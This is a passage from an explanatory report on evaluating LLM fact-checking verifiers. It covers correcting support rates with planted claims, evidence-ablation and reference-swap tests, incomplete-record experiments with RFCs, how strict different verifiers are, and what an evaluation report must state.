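So far, the worked examples have assumed values for coverage, $c$, and false support, $f$. An evaluator can measure both by mixing claims known to be true or false into the verifier's list. The share of planted true claims that the verifier accepts estimates $c$, and the share of planted false claims it accepts estimates $f$. Both estimates include the verifier's own reading errors. Solving $S = pc + (1-p)f$ for the share of true claims then gives

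$$p = \frac{S - f}{c - f}.$$

Suppose planted claims give these values for generator A.

| Evidence set | Support rate | Coverage | False support | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 93% |
| Corpus 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 93% |

The support rates differ by 30 points, but the estimates agree, as they should if the planted claims resemble A's own.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model verifiers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the labelled examples to make that interval narrower.

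The correction needs many labelled claims. With only 100 planted true claims, the coverage of 0.64 could be off by about nine points either way, which would put A's accuracy between 81% and 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the verifier separates true from false poorly, because $c - f$ is then close to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a check on whether recommended items were in a catalogue. Its MovieLens data had only three labelled examples of items outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

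*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also notes that one set of labelled examples can serve several models only if the verifier makes the same errors on each. Information asymmetry breaks this condition. If the evaluator took the planted claims from B's sources, coverage on corpus 2 might be 0.93 instead of 0.64, and the formula would give 63% for A's accuracy. Planted true claims must therefore come from the kind of source the generator used.

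An alternative called PPI++ uses human labels on the generator's own text instead of planted claims. Suppose people check 100 of A's claims and find 93 true. The verifier accepted 58 of those 100 but 60% of A's claims overall, so the sample was slightly harder than average. In its simplest form, PPI++ adds the two-point difference to the human result, giving 95%.

Planted false claims must be as hard to reject as the generator's real errors. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a verifier's cutoff to catch 90% of a set of easy unsupported citations, which paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same research paper. The same cutoff caught only 37% of harder cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but people had labelled the citation unsupported.

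The evidence matters as well as the difficulty of the claims. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested a panel of verifiers on 190 true and 190 false scientific claims. When the search found the reference source, the panel accepted 1.2% of the false claims (about 1 of 83), compared with 4.7% (about 5 of 107) when the search missed it. The panel accepted so few false claims that the difference could be chance.

Altering a date or a name doesn't test for copied errors, because the corpus usually won't contain the altered version. *DREAM* (2026) deals with this by pairing false claims with web pages that appear to support them. It has 15 pairs of true and false claims, each with a matching link, and mixes them into batches with a known share of false ones. A score that tracks truth should fall as that share rises, while a score from a citation check may barely change.

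Published measures of false support can have different denominators. *EAVer* (2026) defines its False Support Rate as the share of unsupported claims that a verifier wrongly labels supported. This rate measures misreading of the evidence and excludes false claims that the evidence supports, such as the misprinted date of the Kivi footbridge.

### Removing the evidence behind a verdict

Removing a source from the evidence set shows which claims depend on it. If A's claims lose support when one website is removed, nothing else in the corpus supports them. This works only if the verifier relies on the evidence. If it answers from memory, its verdict won't change, and the source will look less important than it is.

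Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, built a test that separates access to sources from accuracy. The verifier judges a claim and lists the sentences it relied on. A program deletes those sentences and the verifier judges the claim again, for four rounds. In one case, a small Llama model had correctly accepted the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program deleted the sentence that established this, the model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

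The table gives the share of claims from FEVER, a Wikipedia-based benchmark, that still received their original correct label, "supported" or "refuted". The figures for after the evidence was removed are calculated from the published accuracies and retention rates. A verifier that relied only on the evidence would then score near zero.

| Verifier | All evidence | After first removal | After fourth removal |
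|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fact-checking training | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with and without evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Some verdicts that survived the first removal may be legitimate, since another sentence can state the same fact, but that is less likely after four rounds. Ordinary training made the Llama model more accurate, but its verdicts barely depended on the evidence, because every training example came with the evidence it needed. High accuracy on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a verifier uses the evidence it is given. Deng and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a copy of each training example without the evidence, labeled "insufficient".

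### Holding the claim fixed and swapping the evidence

Replacing the evidence is a stricter test than removing it, because the new evidence requires a different verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave each question two reference answers, the original and a replacement, and two candidate answers, one matching each reference. The verifier saw all four combinations and should have accepted only the two that matched. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, and an answer of "Lehmann" then counts as correct.

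GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. It often rejected answers that matched the reference it was given. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with a verifier's prior beliefs, so the verifiers were probably relying on memory. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, which suggests that newer verifiers follow the evidence much better. The test is still worth running, since Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 81% of one set of claims with no evidence.

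An experiment's instructions have to match its purpose. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives a model fabricated evidence against true claims and for false ones. The model is instructed to use both the evidence and its own knowledge, and to answer only "support" or "refute". That suits a study of how a model weighs evidence against its own knowledge. To test a grounded verifier, the prompt would have to restrict the model to the evidence and allow the answer "insufficient".

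Swapped passages should also have the same length and position as the originals. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) treats both as possible influences on accuracy and tests each model with 44 combinations of length and position. In a crossed design, the combined corpora should yield the same number of passages as each corpus alone, or the verifier will have more to read.

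### Matched controls and gaps in a record

Incomplete evidence can also make a verifier miss an error that other evidence reveals. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using RFCs, the numbered documents that set out technical standards for the internet. New RFCs often replace old ones, and the publisher records which replaced which. The researchers built four kinds of answer from 48 of these replacements.

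| Item | What the answer cites | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A document after its replacement | No |
| Control | The document that replaced it, on the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old document, on a date before its replacement existed | Yes |
| Decoy | An older document that a newer one updated but didn't replace | Yes |

One fault is a citation of RFC 6312, on mobile networks, as the current document in October 2026. RFC 6342, which has the same title and a nearly identical abstract, replaced it in August 2011. The verifier always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that stated the replacement. In most conditions it also saw a line from the record about the cited document.

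With a correct record, each of the four verifiers caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record would catch all 48, so we can infer little from this result about whether they read the documents. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that for 24 of the faults it listed an outdated document as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each verifier caught.

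| Verifier | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record: "in force", with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every verifier did worse with the incomplete record than without it, and most of the missed faults passed without any objection. The statement "No replacement recorded" was true, but it didn't restore the lost detections. The verifiers seem to have treated a gap in the record as evidence that nothing had changed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this reading is defensible when nothing suggests the record is incomplete.

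With the warning, three verifiers again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but their mistakes also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of the 48 decoys with the documents alone, none with the incomplete record, and eight with the warning. The warning apparently made it go back to the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

If the test set had no correct answers, a verifier that objects to every old document would look excellent. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. The reason for an objection matters too. Given only the documents, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but never on the grounds that the document was out of date.

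Deleting a second random set of replacements produced the same drop for all four verifiers, but the two sets covered only 36 different faults because 12 were in both. The decoys are an imperfect control because replacements usually repeated much of the old abstract and decoys usually didn't. Real records also tend to miss particular kinds of change, such as recent ones, rather than a random half as in this experiment.

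Adding a source can change how a verifier treats the rest, so evaluators using the crossed design have to measure the combined score directly. They can't rely on the assumption behind the breakdown of A's and B's claims, that the combined corpora support whatever either one supports.

### Why the verifier's strictness must stay fixed

Verifiers differ in how closely a passage must match a claim for the claim to count as supported. Goyal and colleagues ran two verifiers on the same Reddit Answers claims. MiniCheck, a model built for checking consistency with a source, labeled 28.8% of them unsupported, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 11.0% unsupported. If each verifier had scored a different generator, this gap of nearly 18 points could have been mistaken for a difference in the generators' accuracy.

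Goo and colleagues compared five verifiers on the same scientific answers with citations. The most lenient found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest found 14% to 18%. They also tested the verifiers on 208 claims that people had labelled.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 50% | 92% |
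| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The stricter verifiers catch more bad citations but also reject many good ones, which accounts for much of the rise. Three of the five produce a continuous score, and these separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well once the cutoffs were matched, so the difference is mostly in strictness rather than skill. The three also disagreed about which citations were bad, with one accepting 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

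The correction for planted claims can fail to remove the effect of strictness. If DeBERTa-NLI labels 16% of the citations unsupported, correcting with its rates in the table gives an accuracy of (0.84 − 0.03) / (0.25 − 0.03), or 368%. The rates don't carry over, probably because the citations in the scientific answers were much easier to confirm than the labelled claims.

A verifier's strictness also changes the own-source advantage. If a stricter verifier accepted only three quarters of the claims the original accepted, the advantage in the invented example would fall from 0.28 to 0.21. A strict verifier may also reject paraphrases more often than copied wording, which would favour a generator that copies. Scoring the whole crossed design with a second verifier would show whether the ranking stays the same. A ranking can hold even when the rates change, as in the Reddit Answers audit, where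 finance had the highest unsupported share under both verifiers, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

Using the same model isn't enough to keep strictness fixed. Goo and colleagues warn that showing the verifier only the start of each passage can make the apparent rate of unsupported claims several times higher.

### What a report must state

Amatya and colleagues recommend that future comparisons use a common evaluation, take relevance into account, give claim counts and refusal rates, and release matching code. Goo and colleagues add that an unsupported rate means little without a named verifier and protocol. For its support rate to be comparable with another's, a report must state:

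- the version, prompt and date of each generator, and what it could read when it wrote
- the number of texts, claims and refusals
- how the claims were extracted, which kinds were left out, and whether every evidence set was used to judge the same list
- the contents and date of the evidence set, the search method and queries, the number and length of the passages, and any blocked sites, including copies of the scored texts
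- the verifier's version, full prompt and cutoff for "supported", and whether it could use its own knowledge
- the verifier's accuracy on similar claims labelled by people, separately for supported and unsupported ones
- the counts of supported, refuted and insufficient claims, with unreachable pages and program failures listed separately (Pavlíček and colleagues had 41 failures in 1,465 checks of the full stores)
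- the scoring formula, including whether it averages over claims or texts and how it treats irrelevant or repeated claims
- a margin of error that allows for claims in the same text sharing sources and mistakes
- where generators used different sources, each generator's score on every set of sources and on all of them combined
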